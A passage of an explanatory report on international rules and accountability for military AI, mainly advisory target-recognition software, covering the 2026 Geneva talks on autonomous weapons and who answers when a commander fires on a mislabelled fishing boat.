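British policy covers advisory software more directly. The Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI applies to AI across defence, not just weapons, and requires defence organisations to appoint a senior officer responsible for it. If a British tool produced a false label, an inquiry could at least question that officer about how the tool entered service. The ministry also asks for human involvement suited to the context in weapons that identify, select and attack targets.

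NATO's six principles for using AI, adopted in 2021, also apply beyond weapons. They include clear human responsibility, explainability and traceability, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. They don't specify how a captain should check a track, so each member has to turn them into tests and procedures.

China has supported a ban on autonomous weapons while defining them very narrowly. In a 2022 paper for the UN experts, it classed a weapon as unacceptable if it was lethal, worked without human intervention throughout, could not be stopped, struck indiscriminately and could evolve beyond what people expected. Few navies would want a weapon with all five properties, so a ban on such weapons would restrict China little. China publicly endorses human control, but its public statements don't show what a Chinese captain must verify before acting on a threat rating.

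PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, lists "significant control", "effective control" and "appropriate levels of human judgement" as possible standards. A captain could not tell from these phrases alone whether any of them requires her to call the lookout.

### What states agreed in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, its expert group on lethal autonomous weapons agreed on non-binding elements of a possible instrument. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries took part in the agreement.

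The rules concern weapons. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. A tool that labels a ship and leaves the firing to a person doesn't fit that description, and the draft has no provision on decision support.

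A ship's combat system might be covered by the rules. According to a United Nations transcript from the last day of the talks, the chair recorded that the test is what a system is capable of doing, whatever its designers intended. Aegis can fire automatically, so it would seem to be covered even when its crew has set it to wait for human approval. A government therefore couldn't avoid the rules just by telling sailors to approve each shot. It could still avoid them by building a system that can't fire until somebody presses a button, even if that person can't judge the target.

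Delegates also argued about a phrase that excludes some weapons aimed at targets people have already chosen. The adopted version says "specific group of targets", but the ICRC, Pakistan, Brazil and others wanted "group of specific targets". OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, an account by a South Korean peace campaigner who attended, explains the fear that a group could be defined only by a description. A farmer in a khaki shirt carrying a long tool might match a description of a soldier.

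The chair's recorded understanding addresses much of this worry by limiting the phrase to a group that the people behind the attack have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. At sea, four boats that a crew has been tracking would count, but "any fast boat in the strait" would not. But a government could later dispute this explanation, because it is in the meeting record and not in the text.

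The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures such as limiting the area, duration and number of attacks, and having a human assess the legal obligations. By OhmyNews' account, the United States, supported by Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea, got the order reversed to "control and human judgment". Egypt objected that control means little without judgement, and that the new order might let a state comply by fitting a machine with safety devices. China, Ireland, Norway, Pakistan and Brazil also wanted judgement first.

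Ireland and Norway then secured a sentence stating that, however control is exercised, "human beings need to exercise judgement" about the measures needed to comply with the law, and must carry out those measures. That requirement matters more than the word order because it means somebody must decide whether the safeguards are adequate.

The group also cut material that would have helped an investigator. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had called it essential to keep requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The version that OhmyNews describes no longer contains any of those four words, or a ban on making or stockpiling weapons that can't comply with the law. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Britain had explained earlier in the week that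 traceability means being able to reconstruct the data and logic behind an AI system's output. It preferred to refer only to explainability, which it considered closely related. But an explanation given to a commander before she acts doesn't replace the records an inquiry needs afterwards.

The December draft asked states to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* notes that this wording replaced "detect, correct or mitigate". The change is unfortunate, because a navy can't tell whether it has prevented automation bias without trying to detect it.

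In September, Mozambique wanted to keep the provisions on bias, and Ukraine wanted to make them obligations by replacing "should" with "must". The United States proposed wording that linked automation bias to accountability. In the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, from the following week, the chair's summary mentions only a broad range of risk-mitigation measures, so it doesn't establish whether the clause on automation bias survived.

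### Would binding rules help?

The United States and Russia oppose a new treaty because they consider existing law sufficient, according to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. Russia told the September preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Türkiye accepted the experts' report on the understanding that its references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard, and doesn't read them as requiring constant direct control.

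Supporters of a treaty reply that general duties leave too much open to interpretation. Austria warned that having many national interpretations could undermine the law, and said that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the report's statement that compliance requires human control and judgement, but blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. It counted 76 states in favour of negotiations.

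Existing law already forbids an attack on a fishing boat, as the objectors say. But it doesn't specify how a navy should test a target-recognition model or how long a reviewer needs, and governments have had years to agree on these points informally and haven't. Binding rules would therefore add something for autonomous weapons, but much less for the destroyer's commander, because the draft elements don't cover AI advice.

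The ICRC wants a treaty to go beyond existing law by banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. The restriction makes sense because a warship is still military after everyone gets off, unlike a bus that was carrying soldiers. But it protects a fishing boat only if the system can tell the boat from a warship, which is the most uncertain judgement at sea.

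The convention's review conference ended early on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. Governments gave the experts until the end of 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to the Turkish news site Anews. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states that expressed support for a treaty during the conference, but the convention works by consensus, so a few states could block a binding protocol. In a statement quoted by Anews, the ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. Campaigners see the Assembly as an alternative forum, but a treaty made there might not include the countries with the most advanced weapons.

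### Rules for military AI more broadly

Political agreements outside the convention do cover decision support. The United States launched a declaration on military AI in 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. Under it, governments should train the people who use or approve AI so that they understand its limits and can reduce automation bias. The declaration addresses the commander's problem more directly than anything in the Geneva draft, but it isn't binding.

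The REAIM summits on responsible military AI, which began in The Hague in 2023, also address AI beyond weapons. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the final declaration, and the United States and China did not. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly opened its own discussion of military AI with a resolution that Russia voted against. Advisory software may fit better into these broader discussions than into a weapons treaty, but they have so far produced principles and meetings but no inspections.

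### Who answers for the fishing boat?

Suppose the destroyer's commander fires on the unidentified ship and kills six fishermen. The software had labelled the ship hostile, and she didn't ask the lookout. An engineer knew that the model did badly with fishing boats, and the headquarters that accepted the tool hadn't asked about that weakness.

| | Contribution to the mistake | Possible consequence | Main obstacle |
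|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Gave the order without a check she had time for | Discipline or prosecution | An honest mistake is seldom a war crime |
| Superiors | Accepted the tool, wrote the procedures, set the pace | Loss of post; discipline | Many offices share the decisions |
| Developer | Did not pass on a known weakness | Loss of contract; damages | Courts may protect military contractors |
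| State | Is responsible for its armed forces | Compensation | It may pay without admitting fault |

War crimes generally require intent, although some international judgments have also accepted recklessness. If the commander honestly believed that the boat was attacking, she probably did not commit a war crime. National military law can also punish negligence. An American officer can face a court-martial for neglecting her duties or negligently endangering her ship, so she might be held responsible for a careless intercept that ended in a collision, even if nobody fired.

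The destroyer commander's superiors may answer under the doctrine of command responsibility, which makes commanders liable if they knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. But software is not a subordinate that commits crimes, and if the destroyer's commander made an honest mistake, there may have been no crime for her admiral to prevent. His decision to accept an inadequately tested tool would be a better basis for holding him responsible.

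The Vincennes case shows how hard it is to hold a system's developer legally responsible. Relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case because American law bars such claims over the armed forces' wartime activities, and the court extended this protection to the contractors. Iran also took the United States to the International Court of Justice. The two countries settled in 1996, and no court ever decided who was at fault. Under the settlement, the United States paid $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability.

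### Does the last person absorb the blame?

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned that a human operator may wrongly take the blame for a technological system that they had only limited control over. Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" because the operator protects the system from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. This could happen in the fishing-boat case, because the log names the commander but not the engineer or whoever set the threshold for "hostile".

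In the naval view, a captain accepts responsibility for mistakes when she takes command. Under US Navy regulations, a commanding officer's responsibility is "absolute", and she can't delegate it along with the work. Captains have always depended on navigators, engineers and radar operators whose work they couldn't fully check. Because captains answer for the result, they have a strong reason to train these people and question them. If a captain could blame the software, she would have less reason to insist on a lookout.

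This is a good argument for holding the captain responsible, but not for holding only her responsible. She can train or replace a radar operator, but she can't retrain a model that the fleet has installed, and she may not be allowed to switch it off. Sharing responsibility also doesn't make anyone less responsible. The commander can be fully responsible for failing to ask the lookout even if headquarters is also fully responsible for accepting the tool without asking about fishing boats.

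Blame did not always fall on the last person to act in these accidents. After the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, Defense Secretary Carlucci decided not to discipline anyone. The captain of the Gettysburg lost his command, but the Navy also paid to repair the faulty equipment, so it evidently recognised that he wasn't the only cause.

To divide responsibility fairly, a navy has to keep a log of orders and also record the version of the model, the settings and who chose them, the test results and who received them, and the state of each sensor when the label appeared. Britain's definition of traceability covers much of this list.

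### Who checks the superiors?

Courts rarely review decisions about staffing and procedure, so inspectors and legislators have to examine them. On 13 May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general reported on the department's programme for reducing civilian harm, which began in 2022 after scrutiny of earlier American strikes. According to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026), officials had proposed eliminating or greatly reducing major parts of the programme, including a centre of expertise that a law requires. The department had asked Congress to repeal that law in May 2025.

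The inspector general also found that the programme had begun to shrink before anyone formally decided its future. Meetings stopped, staff left or moved to other jobs, and some of the funding ended. As a result, the department might not be complying with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told a House committee that reorganisation explained some of the disruption and that the Pentagon remained committed to the work. Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, didn't believe the programme was merely moving and accused the department of breaking the law.

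Even if Driscoll is right, the way the programme shrank creates an accountability problem. When meetings lapse and posts stay empty, there may be no signed closure order that an official can be asked to defend. Commanders are still left with fewer people who could tell them that a building is a school. The report wasn't about AI, but these are some of the people whose judgement doesn't depend on the targeting software.

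The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) announced a hearing on the human rights and humanitarian implications of military AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at the 16 September hearing warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. The commission can't pass laws, so its hearings mainly inform and pressure the members of Congress who can.

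A week later, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials, concerned that the department had put adopting AI ahead of governing it and that faulty operations may have resulted (Briseño, 2026, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*). To find out, investigators would need to know how long reviewers had for each target, which warnings they saw and who told them to continue.
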